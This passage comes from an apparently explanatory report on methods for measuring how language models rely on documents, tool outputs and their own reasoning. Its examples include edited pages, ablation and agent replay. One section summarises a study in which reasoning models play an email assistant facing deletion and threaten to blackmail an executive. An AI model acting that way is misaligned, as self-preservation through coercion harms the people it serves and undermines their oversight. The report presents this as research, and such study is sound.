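| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct documents equally often, as the second column shows, but Claude Opus was better at rejecting false ones. The difference in the first column therefore doesn't mean that Claude Opus used documents much less than GPT-4o.

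These models are now old, but newer ones also seem to accept plausible errors more readily than obvious ones. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on specialist questions in health, psychology and economics. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time without a document, then added an encyclopaedia-style article that argued for the most believable wrong answer. Across the models, most answers followed the article, whereas most did not follow the documents in FaithEval, an older benchmark whose documents openly contradict common knowledge. The two tests use different questions, so plausibility may not be the only cause of the difference.

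Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Mentions were least common in psychology, where the models also adopted the most errors. Responses that mentioned the conflict usually kept the model's own answer, but some, especially from Gemini and the Qwen model, still followed the article. The reasoning of Gemini and the two open models also mentioned conflicts more often than their responses to the user did.

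An adoption rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that applies a 60-day limit silently and one that applies it but warns that the page looks wrong. An evaluator who cares about the difference has to score warnings separately.

### Synthetic conflicts and retrieved evidence

All these studies deliberately show the model a contradiction. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) examined how closely such tests resemble ordinary search results. They took 1,329 fact-checked claims, ran automated web searches for evidence, and had people label what each of 5,490 passages implied about its claim. They compared this dataset, DRUID, with two synthetic ones. CounterFact consists of short template sentences, and ConflictQA is Xie and colleagues' dataset.

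About half of the passages in DRUID took no clear position on the claim or contained too little information to settle it. Synthetic datasets have almost no such passages, because their designers write each text to support or refute something. The answers Llama 3.1 8B gave without evidence conflicted with 97 per cent of the supporting passages in CounterFact, 71 per cent of the refuting passages in ConflictQA and 58 per cent of the supporting passages in DRUID. Fact-checkers tend to pick disputed claims, so the rate of conflict in everyday searches could be even lower.

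To measure how much the models used the evidence, the team asked whether each claim was true, with "True", "False" and "None" as possible answers. Let $p_0(t)$ be the probability of answer $t$ without the evidence and $p_E(t)$ its probability with it. The change is a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

$$\Delta(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_E(t) - p_0(t)}{1 - p_0(t)} & \text{if } p_E(t) \ge p_0(t) \\[2ex] \dfrac{p_E(t) - p_0(t)}{p_0(t)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

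The score, called accumulated context usage (ACU), averages the three scaled changes after reversing the sign for the two answers that the evidence does not favour. Suppose a passage that refutes a claim raises the probability of "False" from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers "True" from 0.6 to 0.15 and "None" from 0.2 to 0.05. The scaled changes are 0.75, −0.75 and −0.75, so the score is 0.75. A negative score means the model moved away from the answer the evidence implied. Because the baseline is the claim without evidence, ACU measures the size and direction of the effect of removing the evidence, rather than how often the model adopts the answer it supports.

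On the synthetic datasets, scores were high for supporting evidence and often negative for refuting evidence. On DRUID, scores for supporting evidence were lower, and models rarely moved away from the evidence. Synthetic tests can therefore overstate both how strongly a model follows its documents and how often it reacts against them. No single property of a DRUID passage, such as its length or similarity to the claim, predicted its influence well.

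The comparison covers one task and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Its datasets differ in their claims as well as their evidence. The comparison doesn't give a correction factor for other tests, but it is a good reason to edit a page the system retrieved instead of writing a new one. The edited refund policy would then keep the length, layout and irrelevant paragraphs of the real page.

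### Replacing every familiar name

An edit that contradicts the model's memory tests both its ability to read the new text and its ability to set aside what it knows. One way to separate these abilities is to replace every familiar name and number, so that the model has no memory of the subject to set aside.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) edited the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They replaced people, places, dates and quantities with invented ones of the same kind and wrote rules to keep each text consistent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers of injured and dead must add up to the new total. Events must also stay in the same order, and lifespans must be realistic. Each article came with 12 questions and 10 invented versions.

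All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, but only three models had a statistically significant drop on those whose answers stayed the same. Across all question types, the accuracy of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 per cent.

When the models failed a reasoning question whose answer had changed, they gave the original answer in only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of cases, so they were not simply reciting the real facts. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models reason in some less direct way, but the researchers did not identify it. A small drop in accuracy after an edit can therefore come from the loss of familiar material, even if the model takes its answers entirely from the text.

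They also tried replacing only a random share of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share approached half, then partly recovered as it approached 100 per cent. Documents that mixed real and invented facts were harder than fully invented ones, probably because the remaining real names led the model to recall memorised facts that contradicted the new text.

### What surrounds the passage

How often a model adopts the same edited text can vary greatly with how the prompt introduces it. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) put a wrong answer before each of 500 multiple-choice questions, in the form "The answer is (B)" followed by the text of that option. They changed only the label before this sentence. Without the inserted answer, GPT-5.5 answered 85.4 per cent of the questions correctly.

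| Label before the wrong answer | GPT-5.5 gave that answer |
|---|---|
| "Instruction" | 95.6% |
| "Reference" | 80.2% |
| No label | 72.4% |
| "Evidence" | 71.6% |
| "Example" | 11.4% |

The other three models also adopted the wrong answer least often under "Example". Their highest rates came from different labels, and for Llama 3 8B that label was the made-up word "Zorple". A preference for authoritative labels therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

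The label changes what the sentence means as well as how it looks, and a model may be right to ignore an "example", since an example answer need not belong to the question at hand. The setting is also unusually direct, because the text names an option that the model can copy. When Zhu and colleagues instead put the wrong answer into a short background passage, adoption was 39 per cent under both "Reference" and "Instruction" and 23 per cent under "Example". This 16-point gap is a better guide to retrieved documents, and it is still large enough to reverse a comparison between two systems that use different labels.

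Instructions can have an even larger effect. In Jeripity Venkata's study, adoption was close to 100 per cent when the prompt told models to use only the document, and between 6 and 71 per cent when it told them to use their own knowledge. Adoption also fell, to 85 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84 per cent for GPT-5.5, when the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed.

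If the evaluator leaves out the rule in the refund agent's system prompt, the measured adoption rate could therefore be much lower than the deployed agent's. The evaluator should keep the system's own prompt and labels and report their exact wording, as Zhu and colleagues recommend.

### Making a good edit

A good edit changes one fact everywhere it appears. The policy page might give the limit as "30 days" in one place and "one month" in another, and the help-centre article might repeat it. The old limit can also remain in the agent's earlier replies or in a tool output. If any copy keeps the old limit, the test measures how the agent resolves a disagreement between sources, which can change the result substantially. When Xie and colleagues showed GPT-4 one passage that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it, the memorisation ratio was 65 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent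 when both passages contradicted its memory.

The rest of the page has to fit the new fact. If the page includes an example in which the shop rejects a return on day 40, a 60-day limit makes that example wrong, so it has to change too, just as the monument had to go in the passage about London. But the evaluator should add no new arguments for the 60-day limit, or the test will partly measure how persuasive they are. To check the edit, the evaluator can have a second model answer the question from the edited page alone. If that model doesn't reliably give the intended answer, low adoption by the agent is only weak evidence that it doesn't rely on the page.

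The new value should also be believable, unless the test is whether the agent notices absurd ones. Shops offer 60-day and 90-day returns, so both are reasonable choices.

Finally, the evaluator needs to know in advance how the answer should change. Some edits remove the support for one answer without supporting another. Chen and colleagues, for example, changed a sentence to say that a team did not win its division in 1995. The edited sentence no longer answered the question about the team's last win, so there was no adoption rate to calculate. In the refund case, the evaluator can predict the answer from the order date. The agent should refuse the refund under any limit below 45 days and pay it under any longer one.

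Changing the limit from 30 to 40 days is a useful control, because it alters the same words as changing it to 60 but the agent should still refuse. If the agent starts paying refunds under a 40-day limit, it is reacting to something other than the rule or getting the arithmetic wrong. An edit that keeps the meaning, such as "thirty days" for "30 days", tests the effect of wording alone. When Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", their model gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15 per cent of the time. Some of those answers were only different forms of the right name, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. Without this check, an evaluator could mistake such answers for an effect of changing the fact.

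## How an unnatural substitute distorts the estimate

When an evaluator deletes, blanks or replaces the refund policy, the measured effect includes side effects of the change as well as the effect of the missing information. The measured effect can therefore have three parts.

- Loss of information: the agent no longer sees the 30-day limit.
- False information: the substitute states or implies something new. A placeholder such as "[document removed]" could suggest that the shop has withdrawn its policy.
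- Disturbance: the altered context is so unlike the training data that the agent answers differently for that reason alone.

Only the loss of information shows how much the agent relied on the limit. To separate the parts, imagine two more contexts that both look ordinary to the model. One lacks the limit and adds nothing. The other also lacks it, but contains whatever the substitute implies. If $p$ is the refusal rate in each context, then

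$$p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{sub}} = \underbrace{(p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{lack}})}_{\text{loss of information}} + \underbrace{(p_{\text{lack}} - p_{\text{false}})}_{\text{false information}} + \underbrace{(p_{\text{false}} - p_{\text{sub}})}_{\text{disturbance}}$$

The equation always holds because the middle rates cancel. But the evaluator observes only the rates with the original page and with the substitute, and has to estimate the other two. A good matched replacement gives a rate close to $p_{\text{lack}}$.

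### Overwriting values inside a network

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks have a similar problem. They ablate a component by overwriting its output with another value, then measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give two reasons why the predictions get worse. Overwriting removes any information the original output carried about the input. The new value may also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting information of its own. That information can make the model treat the input as a different one, which corresponds to false information. It can also be inconsistent with what other components have computed, which corresponds to disturbance because later activations are then unlike any that occurred in training.

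A component always outputs something, so researchers can't simply leave it out, as they can with a page. They have to choose a value:

- Zero ablation uses zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its output on an edited copy of the same input, for instance with different names.
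- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson propose, uses the one constant that does the least harm.

Let $M(x)$ be the model's normal output for input $x$, $M(x, a)$ its output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ a measure of the difference between them. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all insert a value that doesn't depend on the input, so they all remove the same information about it. If zero ablation does more harm than optimal ablation, lost information can't explain the difference. Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing. Random values can't do less harm on average than $a^*$, the value optimal ablation inserts, because $a^*$ is chosen to do the least harm of any single value.

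The test used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The table gives the size of optimal ablation's effect relative to that of each other method.

| Method | Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
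|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

By this reasoning, spoofing accounted for at least 89 per cent of the effect of zero ablation on the median component. It accounted for at least 82 per cent with resample ablation, even though that method inserts values the component produces on other inputs. A value can therefore be natural in itself and still mislead the model or clash with the rest of the network, like the page from another retailer mentioned earlier.

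The same comparison between methods works for text. If several replacement pages all lack the 30-day limit, the one with the smallest effect gives the best upper bound on the effect of losing that information. A page with a much larger effect probably adds false information or disturbance.

The optimisation itself carries over less well. A constant removes only information that varies between the inputs. If every test conversation contained the same policy page, the least harmful constant would be that page, and the page's measured effect would be zero. The evaluator would need conversations from shops with different time limits on returns. A replacement can also have a small effect for the wrong reason. For example, if the replacement page contained no time limit but ruled out returns of opened headphones, the agent would still refuse the return. The evaluator could expose this by testing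 orders that are returnable under the original policy as well as orders that are not.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that results also depend on method in research on circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers believe perform a particular task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still does the task. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of choices, such as which value to insert and at which tokens. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes in these choices could alter a circuit's score considerably. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation, much as reliance depends on the comparison text.

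### Unfamiliar inputs are not always harmful

Research on network internals suggests that, even if unfamiliar inputs are what distort the estimate, measuring how unfamiliar each one is and rejecting the worst would not be enough to prevent the distortion.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can push a model's state outside its natural range. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal position of one state with the vertical position of another can produce a point at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc, even though each coordinate is ordinary on its own. They also found that three common intervention methods produce such unnatural states in practice.

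Some of these states are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the layer's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call other cases "pernicious". In these, the unnatural state activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. The model may even give the answer the researcher expected, but by a different mechanism. Whether this matters depends on the claim, since it undermines an account of how the model normally works more than a description of what it does after the intervention.

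Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural states can identify the pernicious cases. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find out which interventions had produced the expected answer only through a planted pathway.

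They then scored how well two common distance measures picked out the misleading interventions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the others. No score on either task exceeded 0.62. Because the pathways were artificial, the experiment can't show how common the problem is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on individual units behaving outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen model, the figure was about 30 per cent for one optimised method on a grammar task.

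The experiment concerns internal states, but the same caution applies to measures based on the probability a model assigns to an altered text, such as the Gemma measurements described earlier. A negative control, which applies the same change to text that should not matter, is more informative because it measures the model's answers directly.

### Overstated and understated reliance

If an unnatural substitute disrupts the model, the test overstates how much the model relies on the original text. As described earlier, masking 32,000 tokens of neutral filler halved one model's accuracy, although the filler contained nothing the model needed. The test understates reliance if the model ignores the substitute or corrects it, because the answer then stays the same and the original text looks unimportant.

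The direction of the distortion also depends on which behaviour the evaluator counts. If a garbled policy page leads the refund agent to pass the case to a human colleague, refusals fall and the page looks more influential than it was. If the agent instead refuses whenever something is unclear, refusals stay high and the evaluator may miss a real dependence on the page.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, show how often models recover. They worked with nine open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and used only problems that all of them had solved. They cut each chain at one of five points, altered it, and had the model continue eight times. The alterations included a false mathematical fact, random characters and an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia.

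Most models still reached the right answer nearly every time a step was replaced. In one example, a paragraph about slavery appeared in the middle of a number puzzle. The model wrote that the paragraph was unrelated to its problem and returned to the puzzle. An evaluator who compared only final answers would conclude that the replaced step hardly mattered, but the model may have worked it out again. Recovering lengthened the reasoning, by an average of 167 per cent for QwQ-32B after a Wikipedia paragraph.

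A paraphrase that kept the meaning caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. The comparison isn't quite even, because the paraphrase covered all the reasoning up to the cut, while the other alterations affected only the latest step. But the paraphrase also removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". These normally appear in about 15 per cent of sentences, but they appeared in only 8 per cent of the sentences the models wrote after the paraphrase. Most models' chains also became much shorter. An edit that seems to leave the content alone can therefore do more damage than a false statement, which is a good reason to test a sham edit (one that changes only the wording) instead of assuming it has no effect.

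### Sentences the model might have written itself

Having the model write a substitute can make it more natural. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls inserted text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. The paper studies four reasoning models in a fictional blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is about to wipe Alex and is having an affair, and in some runs the model threatens to expose the affair. The paper also uses a scenario about whistleblowing.

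The researchers inserted short sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many of the model's continuations from the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

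The table shows what the model did immediately after the insertion. The model could continue as before, acknowledge the sentence but keep its plan, or change its plan.

| Scenario and source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged | Plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Blackmail: handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail: same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
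| Blackmail: resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: another model | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Whistleblowing: handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing: same model, other context | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Whistleblowing: resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

Resampled sentences shifted the plan more often than off-policy sentences did, by only about 3 to 5 percentage points in the blackmail scenario and by 9 to 17 points in the whistleblowing scenario. The difference in final behaviour was larger. Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while some resampled sentences eliminated the behaviour. The table covers only the 128 characters on either side of the insertion, so a model could change its plan there and return to the old one later.

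An evaluator who used only handwritten doubts would therefore underestimate how much doubt can influence these models. But the sentences also differed in content. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the plan the model has just described, whereas "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere. This specificity may explain part of the resampled sentences' advantage. Using the model's own token probabilities to help choose off-policy sentences did not make them as effective as resampled ones, so a high probability is not enough to make a sentence effective.

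The advantage may not hold for other tasks either. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences shifted the model's approach in 64.7 per cent of cases and resampled ones in 55.1 per cent. Handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9.2 per cent of cases, compared with 32.3 per cent for resampled ones.

### Ideas that return after removal

Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning can also understate its importance, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues measure this as resilience, the number of times they have to resample before the idea stays away. They then compare runs in which the idea never returns with runs that contain the original sentence $S_i$:

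$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid \text{nothing similar from position } i \text{ on})\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the type of final response, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. When the researchers removed each sentence once and ignored later repetitions of its idea, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. When they required that the idea not reappear, sentences that set out a plan stood out as more important.

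Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had very little effect. They stopped reappearing after about one to four resamples, and their importance scores were about 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the blackmail, although they don't consider the result definitive.

The emails about the shutdown remained in the context, so a model could respond to the threat without restating a wish to survive. The measure also selects runs by what the model wrote later. When a run never returns to a plan for blackmail, the model has often already chosen something else, which may inflate the score for plans.

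### Why reasoning differs from supplied text

These results apply only partly to documents and other supplied text. A model can often work out a missing step of its own reasoning from the question, but the refund agent can't work out the shop's policy from an order record. A model may also be less likely to challenge a document than its own reasoning. In the tests by Jeripity Venkata described earlier, several models that had learned a fact well almost always followed a single false sentence about it.

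The distinction between on-policy and off-policy text also means something different for text the model didn't write. The refund agent didn't write the policy page, so a replacement written by the agent wouldn't necessarily be more natural. The closest equivalent to on-policy text here is a page that the shop's search could have returned.

It isn't clear that models recognise their own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains they gave to four open models and warned the models that the chains might have been altered. The models' accuracy in spotting altered chains was usually only slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance, and was about the same for other models' reasoning as for their own. Without the warning, their accuracy was no better than chance.

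When Napa and colleagues told models that one irrelevant step had been inserted and asked where it was, the models located it in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of cases on one set of exam questions, compared with low single-digit percentages for a deleted or paraphrased step. The weak effect of handwritten sentences may therefore have more to do with how well they fit the argument than with whether the model detects that they are foreign. This is another reason to replace supplied text with text that suits the conversation.

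### What a test of one fixed model can show

When an evaluator replaces some words in a single trained model's input and the prediction changes, the replacement caused the change. Hase and colleagues therefore concede that a common objection to unfamiliar inputs is too simple for such a model. The objection is that nobody can tell whether the model did worse because it lost information or because the input was strange. If the altered input had been familiar, the model would have been trained on different data and so would have been a different model.

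Hase and colleagues' own objection is to a mismatch between what people expect the test to show and what it measures, which they call social misalignment. Someone who reads that a word was important to a classifier expects this to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. On an unfamiliar input, the score also reflects arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights, as in their earlier example of the mask token.

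In the refund example, the shop might train two copies of the agent that differ only in their random seeds. Both could answer ordinary customers alike but respond differently to a masked policy page. The masking test would be accurate for each copy, but the difference between their results would reveal little about how either uses a normal policy page. Yang and colleagues found some variation of this kind between training runs in their experiment on masked function words.

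The replacement caused the change, but the concession also leaves open whether it did so by removing the policy, adding a mask, or both. The evaluator can investigate this with a negative control and a more natural replacement, without training another model.

### Training on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues propose changing the training so that inputs with missing words are no longer unfamiliar to the model. For each example in a training batch, their method, Counterfactual Training, adds an incomplete copy with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words, so the model learns from data how to respond when words are missing.

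The training lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On incomplete inputs, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the differences between deletion, mask tokens, zero vectors and attention masks. The largest remaining significant difference was 2.2 points, when 80 per cent of the words were missing.

Counterfactual Training also changed how important words seemed to be. Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal would lower the model's confidence most. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the words that random search found lowered an ordinary BERT model's confidence by an average of 55.8 points, compared with 31.6 for the model with Counterfactual Training. They take such gaps as evidence that unfamiliar inputs can heavily influence the scores.

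O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, used retraining for a related purpose. They wanted to know which features of distant text help a language model predict the next word. For each way of altering that text, such as shuffling it or keeping only the nouns, they trained a new model with the GPT-2 architecture on Wikipedia articles altered in that way. If $L$ is a model's average prediction error, the share of useful information that an alteration removes is

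$$\frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

where the three models trained with altered, full and no distant text, respectively. A value of 0 means that the alteration removed nothing useful, and 1 means that it removed everything.

O'Connor and Andreas trained models on text with some of the words deleted. Deleting everything except the nouns removed only 20 per cent of the useful information for predicting the 256 tokens after the altered text, and keeping the verbs as well reduced the loss to 13 per cent. Similar deletions worsened predictions much more for a model trained on normal text. Since the deleted words contained little that a model trained on such text needed, much of the damage probably came from unfamiliar input.

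Retraining, the method O'Connor and Andreas used, measures how much information a certain type of model could extract from a text, but an evaluator usually wants to know how much an existing model uses. A refund agent trained on conversations without policy pages might learn to infer the usual limit from the rest of the prompt. It could then do well without the page even if the deployed agent couldn't.

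Counterfactual Training can have the same effect, because it rewards a model for finding the answer in whatever words remain. The lower importance scores on BoolQ could therefore reflect both less disturbance and a real change in how the model reads. This matters less if the developer trains the model this way from the start and then deploys it, as Hase and colleagues intend, because the tested model is then the one in use. An outside evaluator can't do this with a finished commercial model.

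### Separating the parts in the refund example

The evaluator can still estimate the parts by comparing several versions of the context. Suppose the refund agent produces the following (invented) refusal rates.

| Version of the context | Refusal rate | Drop from intact |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | – |
| Sham edit ("thirty days" for "30 days") | 88% | 2 points |
| Policy page deleted | 60% | 30 points |
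| Matched page: refund policy without a time limit | 62% | 28 points |
| Policy page masked | 30% | 60 points |
| Irrelevant block of the same length masked | 62% | 28 points |
| Policy reversed (limit changed to 60 days) | 10% | 80 points |

The sham edit has almost no effect, so ordinary rewording doesn't seem to affect the agent's behaviour. Deletion and the matched page each lower the refusal rate by about 30 percentage points. The agent still refuses in about 60 per cent of cases when it can't see the limit, perhaps because it assumes there is one.

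Reversing the policy has a much larger effect because it adds information as well as removing it. If the matched page shows what happens without a limit, removing the 30-day limit accounts for 28 of the 80 points, and adding the 60-day limit accounts for the other 52. Reporting all 80 points would overstate the model's reliance on the original limit.

The 60-point effect of masking needs a different explanation, since masking supplies no new policy. Masking a block that should not matter, such as a page about the history of the company, lowers refusals by 28 points on its own. If the evaluator treats this as the disturbance caused by the mask, the loss of information is

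$$(90 - 30) - (90 - 62) = 60 - 28 = 32 \text{ points}$$

The 32-point estimate is close to the 28 points from the matched page. The intact rate cancels out of the calculation, so the 32 points are the difference between the rate with the irrelevant block masked and the rate with the policy masked. With 200 runs per arm, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 9 points for this estimate and 8 for the matched page, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

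The subtraction assumes that the mask itself lowers refusals by the same number of percentage points wherever it is, and that this drop adds to the one caused by losing the information. Both assumptions could be wrong. The system prompt refers to the policy page but not to the company history, so masking the policy could confuse the agent more than masking the history. The mask can also have less effect when refusals are already rare, because the rate can't fall below zero.

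Other assumptions are just as reasonable and give different answers from the same figures:

| If masking an irrelevant block shows that a mask... | Refusal rate without disturbance | Loss of information |
|---|---|---|
| lowers refusals by 28 points | 58% | 32 points |
| turns 31% of refusals into other answers | 44% | 46 points |
| lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1.71 | 70% | 20 points |

In the second row, 69 per cent of refusals remain with the mask, so the observed 30 per cent corresponds to 44 per cent without it. The third row makes the same correction to the log-odds, which allow for the limits at 0 and 100 per cent.

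The negative control therefore shows that masking overstates the agent's reliance on the policy, but not by how much. The matched page gives a more trustworthy estimate because it needs no large correction.

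## Changing tool outputs in multi-step tasks

The order record is in the refund agent's context because the agent called a tool to retrieve it. The agent wrote a call with the order number, and the shop's software ran it and returned the record in a fixed format, with fields for the number, date and price. The agent may use these fields in later calls, for instance by passing the order number to a tool that pays refunds. Changing one tool output can therefore change the agent's next action, the outputs it receives after that and its final answer.

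A tool output also describes something outside the context. If the evaluator changes the order's age in the output from 45 days to 20, the shop's database still has the original date, and the payment tool may reject the refund. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates the history an agent sees from the state of its environment. Editing only the history measures the effect of what the agent sees. To learn what would happen if the order really were 20 days old, the evaluator has to change the database too.

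### Recorded and live replay

In a recorded replay, the evaluator takes the transcript of a finished run, edits one tool output, and samples only the agent's next step. Everything else before that step is the same in the original and edited transcripts, and no tool has to run. This shows how much the next step relies on the edited output, but not whether the agent would change course later, for example after starting to pay a refund.

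In a live replay, the agent continues from the edited tool output with working tools until it finishes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for explaining agent failures, repeats this many times to get a distribution of outcomes. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses live replay to test search results by deleting one of the ten documents a search returned. A live replay measures the edit's effect on the final outcome, including any effect through later steps.

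*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) separates these effects in an artificial task. A search returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later tool call copies that number 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the final score is the average of the two numbers. Suppose both were 1 in the original run, so the score was 1. Drawing a new search result lowers the expected score to 0.75 if the later call stays as recorded, and to 0.5 if the later call copies the new result, as it copied the old one. Half of the total effect therefore passes through the later call.

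Later steps kept as recorded may no longer fit the changed tool output. When the new search result differs from the old one, the agent would make the recorded call only 10 per cent of the time. In the refund case, a transcript might give the order's age as 20 days and then have the agent say that the order is too old.

Live replay has a different problem because rerunning the agent changes the outcome even without an edit. Suppose Mahale's task also has an earlier step that doesn't affect the score. Rerunning everything after that step draws a new search result, so the expected score falls from 1 to 0.5, and the irrelevant step looks as important as the search. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing two sets of reruns from the same point, one with the original return and one with the edited return. For the irrelevant step, both sets average 0.5. For the search, reruns average 0.95 with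 a result of 1 and 0.05 with a result of 0.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) includes such a control when it tests proposed repairs to failed runs. It replays the agent's original action at the chosen step, lets the agent continue five times, and does the same with the replacement action.

Restoring the environment can introduce differences too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restarted it from the copies, with a fixed program in place of a model. When 5 per cent of tool calls failed at random, the restored run differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points, and at a 20 per cent failure rate it differed at 20. This happened because the copies did not include the position of the random number generator. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. If both arms start from the same copy, comparing them is still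 valid, but the result may not describe the original run.

### How later steps can hide reliance

Suppose the agent sees the edited order date and decides to pay the refund, but checks the invoice before paying and finds the real date there. It then refuses, as it did originally. The unchanged final answer suggests that the agent didn't rely on the order record, although its initial decision was based on it.

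Such checks shrink the measured effect, just as replacement pages that restate the 30-day limit do. Without checks, an edit might change the answer in 80 per cent of runs. If the agent finds the original value and returns to its original answer in three quarters of those runs, the edit changes the final answer in only 20 per cent of all runs. The effect also shrinks if the agent repeats the lookup and the tool returns the real date. The evaluator can apply the edit to every repeated call, but other tools may still show the original value. Applying the edit to every tool tests how much the agent relies on the date, wherever it finds it. Replaying the next step from a recorded run separately tests how much the agent relies on the first tool output.

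Effects can also cancel out. In one in ten runs of Mahale's task, the later call reverses the search result. Changing the search result in those runs moves the two numbers in opposite directions, so the score stays at 0.5 even though the search result contributes to it.

An unchanged answer may also mean that the agent never called the tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) labels failing to call a tool separately from calling it and ignoring its result, because both can produce the same final accuracy. The benchmark's tools return values that a model is unlikely to guess, which makes it easier to tell whether an answer came from the tool.

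### Deleted, empty, failed and altered returns

The evaluator can change the order lookup in four ways, and each gives the agent a different reason to act.

| Change | What the agent sees | A likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| Call and return deleted | No sign of a lookup | Look up the order |
| Empty result | A successful lookup that found nothing | Ask the customer to check the order number |
| Error | A failed lookup | Try again or report the fault |
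| Different valid date | An ordinary order record | Apply the policy to the new date |

An evaluator who deletes a tool's output also has to delete the call, because many model interfaces reject a call that has no result. In a live replay, the agent will often make the call again and get the original data, so the test measures little more than a delay. Mahale avoids deleting steps because deletion puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) groups deleting, replacing and neutralising an event under one formula for the change in usefulness. The table shows why these three methods can give different results.

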